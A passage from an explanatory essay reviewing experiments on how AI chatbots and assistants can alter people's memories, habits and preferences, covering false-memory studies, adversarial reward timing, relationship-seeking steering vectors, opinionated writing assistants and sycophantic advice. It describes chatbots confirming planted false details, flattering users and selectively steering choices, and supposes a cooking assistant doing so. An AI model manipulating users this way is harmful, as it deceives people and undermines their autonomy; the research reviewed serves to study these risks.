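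The researchers had told this chatbot to confirm the false details. When one participant accepted the detail about the car, it congratulated her and said more about the car's importance. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, it replied that her answer did not match "the records we have", and she later reported seeing the tattoo. The table gives the share of the five false details that participants later reported.

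| Questioning after the video | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so the chat format may not matter much. The GPT-4 chatbot produced more because its replies repeated each false detail and praised people for accepting it. A human interviewer could presumably do the same, but the experiment did not include one. AI's main advantage may be that it can do this cheaply to millions of people.

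Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories lasted a week. But over that week the gap between the GPT-4 group and the group without questioning shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the latter group made more mistakes. The memory test may have caused some of these mistakes by asking about details such as the tattoo.

The researchers also report that the GPT-4 group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the group that wasn't questioned, but their scoring exaggerates the difference. A false memory scores at least 1 for confidence, yet the unquestioned group averaged 0.475, which is possible only if people without false memories counted as zeros. Some of the difference in "confidence" therefore reflects how many people had false memories.

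Altered pictures have a similar effect. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, showed 200 people 24 photographs, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them the set again. For some groups, the researchers had used AI to edit half of the photographs, for instance by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression, to turn photographs into short videos, or both. They then asked everyone what had been in the originals. People who saw the same photographs twice gave false answers to 18.9% of the questions about the 12 pictures edited for other groups. The figure was 23.7% for videos made from the original photographs, 31.4% for edited photographs and 38.7% for videos made from edited ones. The second set carried a label saying that AI had enhanced it, so such a general label evidently doesn't prevent the confusion.

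Subtler misinformation in conversation can also create false memories. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read a news-style article. Some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and the AI either was honest or slipped in false points. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. According to the abstract, the misleading summary increased them too, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that this smaller increase could have been due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

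Talking to a chatbot about an event can also improve people's memory of it. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), a chatbot asked mock witnesses a brief series of questions soon after the event, and they remembered it better in a later, in-depth interview. Recalling something early helps people retain it, so the harm in the MIT experiments came from the false details and the encouragement to accept them.

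### The step nobody has tested

The food experiments show that altering people's beliefs about the past can change what they want, but researchers, not AI, planted those beliefs. In the MIT Media Lab's three studies, AI did alter participants' memories, but these were memories of a stranger's robbery, stock photographs and a news article. None of the three measured what participants wanted afterwards. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI can change a person's desires by altering memories of their own life.

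The pooled food data allow a rough estimate. If a chatbot doubled the effect of a suggestion on belief, from 0.24 to 0.48, and belief affected preference as before, the effect on preference would also double, to about 0.12, which is still small on average. But the average would be misleading if the chatbot could predict who was likely to believe a suggestion. It might learn to tell invented stories only to people who would accept them, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target vulnerable users.

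This guess is about lies, but Ruth's cooking assistant doesn't need to lie, because it selects among true reminders. The false-memory experiments provide little evidence about that method, since they all use false information or altered images. Selective reminders could have a weaker effect than lies, because each brings back only one real event, but the effect could also last longer, because Ruth can check the reminders and find that they are true.

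### What the assistant's record adds

Ruth's memory is a reconstruction that changes as she uses it, while the assistant's memory of her is a stored record, usually short pieces of text such as "burned the risotto in March", which software adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. Changing the record affects Ruth only through what the assistant then writes or does.

The memories an AI assistant stores about a user can be wrong. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the memories that ChatGPT had stored about a group of users. Most were clearly based on what users had written, and more than half were clearly based on the conversation that produced them. But a language model used as a judge rated some as only weakly supported. The paper also found signs that earlier memories may influence how later ones form, so one mistaken memory could lead to others.

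A record of past conversations would make it easier to influence someone's memory. The peach yogurt story changed what people ate only when it was about them, and the researchers had to fake a computer profile to make it believable. An assistant with months of real conversations wouldn't need to fake one. It could also supply the personal details that raised the rate of false memories in the pooled studies, and invite the user to imagine the rest. Because the record holds many true events, the assistant can choose which to bring up, as Ruth's does.

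Users can introduce errors too. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether an assistant accepts a user's false memories. A language model generates memories that conflict with the assistant's information about the user, then writes questions that assume they are true, such as "Do you remember when I told you about…". An assistant that accepts them would be giving the user the kind of confirmation that made the GPT-4 chatbot so effective at misleading witnesses, even though nobody had told it to mislead the user.

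Direct tests of stored records have so far measured effects other than changes in users' desires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a user profile made them agree inappropriately more often. In an experiment on users, described in the next section, giving the model access to chat history had no effect on how engaging or likeable they found it. In the experiment where GPT-4o steered people towards harmful options, every version of the model had information about the participant's personality, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of that information.

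A company with a cooking assistant could run an A/B test of selective reminders. The assistant would truthfully remind some users of their successes, some of their failures, and some of a representative mixture, and the company would count how often each group cooked. To find out whether users' desires had changed, the company would then have to stop the reminders, show everyone their full log, and count again a month later.

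## Experiments on habit

A habit, in the strict sense, is something a person does automatically in response to a cue because she has done it many times in the same context. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024) describe automatic behaviour in *Time to Form a Habit* as efficient and partly outside a person's awareness, intention or control. Reward helps tie the action to the cue. Ruth's cooking assistant supplies both the cue, its offer every evening as she gets home, and the reward, a hot dinner.

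Economists use the word more broadly, calling a product habit-forming if using it today makes someone use it more later, whatever the reason. Few experiments on AI have tested for habits in either sense. Most have asked people how they feel about a chatbot, or paid them to use it, which makes it hard to tell whether they would have come back on their own.

### Steering choices by timing the rewards

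*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested how far an AI system could steer people's choices by controlling when they were rewarded. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. After each choice, they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the system, or "adversary", decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people favour one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

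The researchers first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary, to predict a person's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. They then used the network as a simulated participant to train the adversary, because training it on people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new participants, who picked the target square 70% of the time.

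The adversary assigned rewards to the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when she was unlikely to choose that one. If she tended to try the other square once and then switch back, the adversary put a reward there just after she had left. Every reward was real, and anyone who counted them would have concluded that the system treated the squares equally. Ruth's assistant could do something similar by sending her as many cooking tips as takeaway discounts, but sending most of the tips after she has ordered.

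Most of this leverage came from having the right model of how people learn. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, instead of the network trained on human choices. This adversary got simulated people to choose the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained against the network. Since an even split is 50%, the adversary trained on the wrong model lost about 70% of the advantage.

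In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose only when the rare symbols appeared, and it did not see the person's responses. People still made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In a third task, participants could invest money with the adversary, which decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first, then cut its repayments and gave back nothing in the last round. Another adversary, trained to equalise earnings, left a smaller gap between the two players than random repayments did.

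So a model built from some people's choices can help a system steer someone whose choices weren't in the data. But the stakes were cents, and Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test whether participants still favoured the target square after the adversary stopped. Participants may have formed a false belief about which square paid better, which was reasonable given what they had seen.

### Phone use after a payment stops

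The best evidence about lasting behaviour comes from a field experiment on phone use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

The economists' model gives each person a habit stock, *s*, which grows with use. If *x* is her use in one three-week period, her stock in the next is

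*sₜ₊₁* = ρ(*sₜ* + *xₜ*)

where ρ is the share that survives from one period to the next. In the simpler version of the model, her use is

*xₜ* = (ζ*sₜ* + ξ*ₜ* + γ − *pₜ*) ÷ *b*

Here ζ is the strength of the habit, ξ covers her other reasons for using the apps, and *p* is what an hour of use costs her, including any payment she gives up. γ is temptation, a pull she feels in the moment but would not have endorsed in advance. The larger *b* is, the less her use responds to any of these.

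While the payments lasted, people who could earn them used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others. They were still using them 19 minutes less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. In the model, these figures determine how quickly the habit stock decays:

ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.3

About 30% of the stock therefore survives each three-week period. In this experiment, a third of the change in behaviour remained after three weeks and about a fifth after six, whereas the theorem about influence incentives described earlier assumes that a system can change someone permanently. A system that relied on habits like these would have to keep renewing them. The payments weakened an existing habit, though, and a newly created one might fade at a different rate.

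To measure temptation, the researchers gave some participants an app with which they could set daily limits for themselves. Participants had no financial reason to do so, but most set limits that restricted them, and the average person with access to the tool used the six apps for 24 minutes a day less in the first three weeks. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed temptation completely. In the long run, less use also means a smaller habit stock, which reduces use further. With their estimate that each unit of stock adds 1.15 units of use, the total is

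24.3 ÷ (1 − 1.15 × 0.3/0.7) ≈ 48 minutes a day

or 31% of average use. This is the basis for the researchers' claim that self-control problems cause nearly a third of social media use. The experiment supports the 24 minutes more firmly than the 48. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly over the twelve weeks.

People accurately predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect. But when they learned three weeks ahead that payments were coming, they cut back early by only about 12% as much as the model predicts for someone who takes her habits fully into account. In Shirali's model, a user resists an unwanted recommendation only if she looks far enough ahead. These participants evidently could look ahead but mostly didn't act on what they foresaw.

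The average also hides large differences between participants. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in a policy brief, also with the main title *Digital addiction*, that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%.

The experiment did not vary the algorithms that choose posts and videos, so it cannot show how much they contribute to the habit. It also did not establish that cues were responsible, and the researchers note that people may have used the apps less after the payments ended because their online connections had lapsed. Participants chose to join, and the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when most said they were using their phones more.

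### Wanting more while liking less

Someone can use an app more without enjoying it more. The best-developed explanation comes from research on addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish "wanting", the pull of a reward or its cue, from liking, the pleasure of having the reward. They argue that the brain chemical dopamine drives "wanting" but not liking.

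Some of the evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats never ate voluntarily, but when researchers put something sweet in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more but showed no more pleasure in it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek out rewards.

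Wanting in this sense can be unconscious. In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for a placebo and one for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They insisted that both gave placebo and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

According to the theory, repeated, intermittent use of a drug makes the dopamine system of a vulnerable person overreact to cues associated with the drug. She then wants the drug more, even if she likes it no more than before, or likes it less. This sensitivity can last for months or years after she stops. Robinson and Berridge emphasise that only some people develop it, and that many who take drugs never become addicted. Other researchers think that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal.

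None of this shows that chatbots affect people as drugs do, but it means that ratings and use can move in opposite directions. If Ruth's assistant made her want takeaway more and like it less, its maker would see her ordering more often and giving lower ratings.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for such a split between wanting and liking in people who used a chatbot for a month. They needed versions of the chatbot that differed in how hard they tried to befriend the user. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer. The researchers trained another list of numbers, a steering vector *v*, and added it at one layer of the model Llama-3.1-70B:

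new activations = old activations + λ*v*

They trained *v* on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other formal and distant. The relationship-seeking replies had features such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. A λ of 1 makes the model the friendliest it was in the trials, −1 makes it the coldest, and 0 leaves it unchanged. Written instructions could have produced similar behaviour, but in simulated tests a user could get a model to abandon its instructions by asking it to act differently, while the steered model hardly changed.

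In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy, and to a version with or without a memory of earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered a survey a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within them.

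The table gives the average difference between people who had relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) and people who had relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

| Participants' ratings, on scales from 0 to 100 | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
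| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

In the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people finding the latter more engaging over time. A developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people value friendliness. Waiting a month would reduce this error, but people would still rate the relationship-seeking models higher.

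Wanting is harder to measure. Kirk and colleagues used the weekly rating of sadness, which they call separation distress. It rose by about 1.9 points a week in every group, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking models. But the rise came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been sadness at an ending rather than a growing urge to use the chatbot.

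The researchers also classified participants by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell over the month. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. This pattern was more common with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones, with one extra case for every 23 people. The published odds imply rates of roughly 25% and 21%, so most people who fitted the pattern would probably have done so with either kind of model. Among people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. The classification used only the direction of each change, so it could count someone whose feelings had barely changed.

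At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But on average, participants did not say goodbye more often to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest model.

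People who had used relationship-seeking models rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial answers. This is the clearest evidence of a changed desire. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised the rating by 7.5 points. In the single-session trial, neither difference was clear a month later, which suggests that repetition matters. These are stated intentions, however, and the researchers did not track whether participants acted on them.

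A month of friendlier conversation had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). Relationship-seeking models put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the conversations may have done no direct harm and only taken up time that could have been better spent.

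### The dose that people like best

Of the five versions of the chatbot, people found the moderately relationship-seeking one (λ = 0.5) the most engaging. They liked the λ = 1 version less, perhaps because a chatbot seems false when it displays strong emotions or talks about its own life. Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship also peaked at λ = 0.5.

A company that tuned a chatbot only for appeal would therefore unintentionally end up close to the level of friendliness that creates the most attachment. Some chatbots may already be near that level. When the researchers used another language model to grade the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the scores rose over time, and the median 2025 model was about as friendly as the researchers' own model at λ = 0.28.

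The steering vector affected sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the model agreeing with people.

Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, though it did make them see it as slightly more of a friend. In the version with memory, another model summarised earlier conversations and added the summaries to the chatbot's instructions. Participants noticed the difference, rating this version's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without. The lack of effect on the other ratings may be because friendliness alone creates an impression of personal attention, since people without the memory feature still found relationship-seeking models more personalised. The experiment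 tested memory as a general feature, so it provides little evidence about a system that uses its records to decide what to offer someone and when.

### Trials that found little or no habit

Kirk and colleagues paid people to turn up each weekday, so they could not observe habitual use. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) checked what people did after the payments stopped. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle.

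A follow-up four weeks after the study ended was close to Russell's test of removing the influence. In the Replika group, 14 of 65 people (22%) said they had used Replika again, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the word-game group who said they had gone on playing. Only 6 people were still using Replika, while 26 were still playing the word games.

Some people may have played the games before joining, in which case the study did not create their habit. The games were also an unusually successful product, so the comparison can't show that Replika formed no habits at all. But it is good evidence against the idea that the average person will form a habit of using any companion chatbot within three weeks.

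The trial found no significant differences in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends, though only 155 people completed it, so it could have missed modest effects. But after one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, although the questions don't specify whose company. By the end of the third week, the difference had disappeared.

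Other trials that Guingrich and Graziano review also had mixed results. In a three-week study, 118 people who talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku found it less and less attractive as a companion. In a five-week study of 149 people, researchers encouraged some participants to use chatbots for emotional support. Those participants became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them, and came to like spending time with other people more. In a four-week study of 981 ChatGPT users, loneliness fell slightly, and so did socialising. Heavier users reported more dependence, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and people who were already lonely may have chosen to use ChatGPT more.

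These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, who compared friendlier chatbots with colder ones, because a friendlier chatbot can create more attachment than a colder one and still be easier to give up than Wordle. A minority of users could also become dependent even if the average user does not, and a study with 65 people per group would reveal little about them.

### Whether four weeks is long enough

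In the research that Singh and colleagues reviewed, habits usually took longer to form than the popular figure of 21 days, which comes from a self-help book, *Psycho-Cybernetics*. Two studies of habits such as eating healthily and drinking water found medians of 59 and 66 days, and individuals took from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. People who took up daily stretching needed 106 days on average if they did it in the morning and 154 if they did it in the evening.

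By these figures, four weeks would be enough for some people to form a habit but not for most, and Kirk and colleagues' participants had only about 20 sessions. A habit that hasn't formed after three or four weeks could still form within six months. Because the study was so short, the sadness and intentions that Kirk and colleagues measured are probably not signs of an established habit, although they could make one more likely by giving people a reason to return.

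However, these figures may not apply to chatbots. The review covered only healthy behaviours, which many people find a chore, and excluded attempts to give something up. A conversation that is enjoyable from the first day might become automatic sooner than flossing. It might also take longer if the person opens the chatbot at different times and for different reasons, because there is then no stable cue. Ruth's assistant provides a more stable cue than a companion app, since it makes the same offer at the same moment every evening.

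People who already use AI companions may also adapt to a new one quickly. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 such users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. This was a change in perception, and the study had no comparison group of people without companions. If the views converged because people carry their way of relating to chatbots from one product to the next, trials that recruit mostly newcomers will underestimate how quickly experienced users become attached.

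## Experiments on social learning

People pick up many of their desires from others. A girl who sees her brother treasure a toy may want one too, by imitating him. Kirk and colleagues note that the brain's reward system responds to being liked or understood much as it does to material rewards, so whatever wins approval can become attractive in itself. People also learn from norms what others do or think is right, even when none of those others are present. Whose example, approval and norms people encounter depends on the company they keep. People tend to favour those who share their values, which helps them cooperate but also makes them more willing to accept false information from each other.

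An AI can be a companion whose example and approval matter to the user. It can report what other people do, as Ruth's cooking assistant does when it mentions only the friends who are ordering Thai food. It can also change who she spends time with, most simply by taking up her time. Most experiments have tested AI as a partner in a task or conversation. Selective reports about real friends, like those Ruth gets, seem largely untested.

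Kirk and colleagues describe research from the 1990s in which people preferred computers that matched their personality, became more like them over time and flattered them. These results led to the hypothesis that people automatically treat computers as social beings. If so, a group of machines should be able to exert peer pressure.

### Peer pressure from robots

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested this by adapting an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone who spoke before the participant was working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them on 32% of those trials. This is normative conformity, in which someone follows a group to be accepted, as opposed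 to informational conformity, in which someone who is unsure of the answer treats other people's answers as evidence.

Sixty adults did the same task. A third answered alone, a third after three people, and a third after three humanoid robots. The robots were 58 cm tall, blinked and fidgeted, and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. Adults made more mistakes when the people gave wrong answers, but not when the robots did.

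Children reacted differently. The researchers tested 43 pupils aged seven to nine at their school, about half alone and half with the robots. When the robots were wrong, the children with them made more mistakes than those tested alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer. There were two wrong lines to choose from, so careless mistakes would have matched only about half the time. They did no worse than the children tested alone when the robots were right, which suggests that the robots weren't simply distracting them.

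The children may have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots. Vollmer and colleagues reply that robots usually have owners, and could pass on an owner's authority in ordinary life too. The researchers did not test children answering after other children, so nobody can say whether robots put more or less pressure on them than classmates would. With only 20 adults per group, the researchers could also have missed a small effect on adults.

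The experiment measured what participants said aloud. Asch's participants conformed less when they could write their answers privately, and the children may also have known which line was correct. The results show a change in behavior, which may not have involved any change in belief or desire.

Adults do defer to some machines. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) showed people arrays of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy overall. Participants answered, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33% of trials when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched.

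The faces were harder to judge than Asch's lines, which may help explain why adults followed the AI but not the robots. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, though, because Vollmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adults ignored robots even when the lines were hard to compare. Glickman and Sharot had also told their participants that the AI was trained for the task. Adults may follow a machine mainly when they think it is likely to be right, whereas children may also follow one to fit in.

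### Writing assistants with an opinion

When a writing assistant finishes someone's sentence, its argument reads as that person's own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The others received suggestions from a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against social media.

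Independent judges then labelled the opinion in every sentence. People were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good for society if their assistant favoured it, and twice as likely to argue that it is bad if their assistant opposed it. Convenience explains part of this effect, since it was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

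A survey afterwards asked participants for their own opinion. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. The two assistants shifted survey opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation and written opinions by half of one. Participants evidently adopted only some of the opinions they wrote under the assistants' influence.

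Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. When the assistant agreed with them, only 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and the suggestions shifted them more than fixed text did. Scientific American reports that even participants who used none of the suggested text changed their attitudes.

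The researchers also warned some participants before the task that the assistant might be biased, and told others afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift, although the researchers had based the wording on warnings in real AI products, according to a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), a study of how people write with these tools, suggests why. It draws on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of writing, which left less room for thinking of ideas. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text. So a person can reject every suggestion and still spend the session thinking about the points the assistant raised. A warning may encourage her to judge each suggestion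 more carefully, but it doesn't supply the arguments the assistant left out.

Whether these experiments measured beliefs or desires depends on the question. "Social media is good for society" is a belief, while "The death penalty should be illegal" is closer to a preference about the law. But a person's view of the death penalty may rest on whether she thinks it deters murder, and an assistant could change that belief without changing what she cares about. In both projects, the researchers asked for opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't know how long the shifts lasted.

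### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also influence someone by approving of what she has done. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models nevertheless took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. Training on users' approval can produce this tendency.

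The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that the forum had ruled on, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed people's answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

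| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real disputes, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. The experiments came closest to measuring conduct by analysing letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

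The experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of people's actions, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing between the two chatbots, since the sycophantic one endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

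Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A company that trains on ratings or repeat visits would therefore reward a chatbot for making its users less willing to apologise. Much of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't rate the chatbot.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers presented identical replies as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the "AI" replies less and rated them lower, but those replies changed their judgement just as much. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more easily swayed, and some used words like "fair" or "honest" to describe chatbots that merely echoed their views.

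Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so approval may not be the only cause. A user who hears nothing about her friend's side has less reason to apologise, whatever the reply's tone. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an experiment on ranked-choice voting, varied slanted information and sycophancy separately. Both changed people's attitudes, but slanted information had the larger effect. Both had less effect on people who had already come across ranked-choice voting. Sycophancy might matter more in a quarrel, where the user's own behaviour is in question.

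Willingness to apologise is a desire, or at least an intention, but like the choice of a fitness tracker, it can depend on a belief. A woman who stops wanting to apologise to a friend after a chatbot tells her she was right might want to again once she hears the friend's side. Cheng and colleagues questioned people only after a single reply or conversation, and didn't test whether hearing the other side would reverse the effect.

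### Choosing AI as company

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whom people want to spend time with. It reports a survey of 250 people, followed by two experiments with 851 and 850 people. All participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the chatbot.

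Participants expected a person to be more supportive than a chatbot, by 0.8 points on a 7-point scale, but also more judgmental, by 1.3 points. Those who chose the chatbot expected it to be far less judgmental than a person and almost as supportive. Those who chose a person expected the two to be equally judgmental and the person to be much more supportive.

In the two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with either a chatbot or a stranger, regardless of which they had chosen. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the strangers and the chatbots the same instructions to be supportive. People who wanted the chatbot and got it were 1.2 to 1.3 points more satisfied than people who talked to a stranger. People who wanted a person but got the chatbot rated it about the same on most measures as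 others rated strangers. A language model rated the chatbot's replies as equally empathetic whether people had wanted the chatbot or a person, so the difference seems to come from the participants rather than the replies.

Participants then chose a partner for the next time they had something emotional to discuss. Of those who had just talked to the chatbot, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The gap appeared whether participants had originally wanted AI or a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But the group sizes and participants' original choices together suggest a different emphasis.

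| Share choosing AI | Talked to the chatbot | Talked to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 68% | 62% |
| For next time | 70% | 46% |

Preference for AI barely rose among people who talked to the chatbot, while it fell by about 17 points among those who talked to a stranger. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people discovering that they liked talking to a person. The experiments can't confirm this explanation, because the wording of the choice changed slightly between the two questions and there was no control group without a conversation.

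People's expectations fit this explanation. Those who talked to a stranger rated their partner 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who always confides in a chatbot because she expects people to judge her never has the conversation that would correct that expectation. People also rated the chatbot's emotional support 1.1 points, or 0.9 standard deviations, higher than they had expected.

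The random assignment wasn't perfect. The software moved people to the chatbot if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes, and the researchers excluded conversations with technical problems or very few messages. These exclusions removed more human conversations than AI ones, which may have made conversations with strangers look better than they were. The researchers report that including everyone who had talked to their assigned partner made little difference to the results.

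### A month of personal conversations

Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial to find out whether longer use changes people's preferences. This was the same trial of 981 ChatGPT users whose loneliness and socialising were discussed earlier in connection with habit. Participants talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could select both AI and humans.

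| Topic of conversation | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group used the same product every day for the same month, and their preferences hardly moved, so daily use alone evidently doesn't make people want to confide in a chatbot. After adjusting for people's initial preference for AI and whether they typed or spoke to it, the researchers found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.0 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The odds of choosing a human were 44% lower in the personal group. The open-ended group's drop in choosing humans could have been due to chance.

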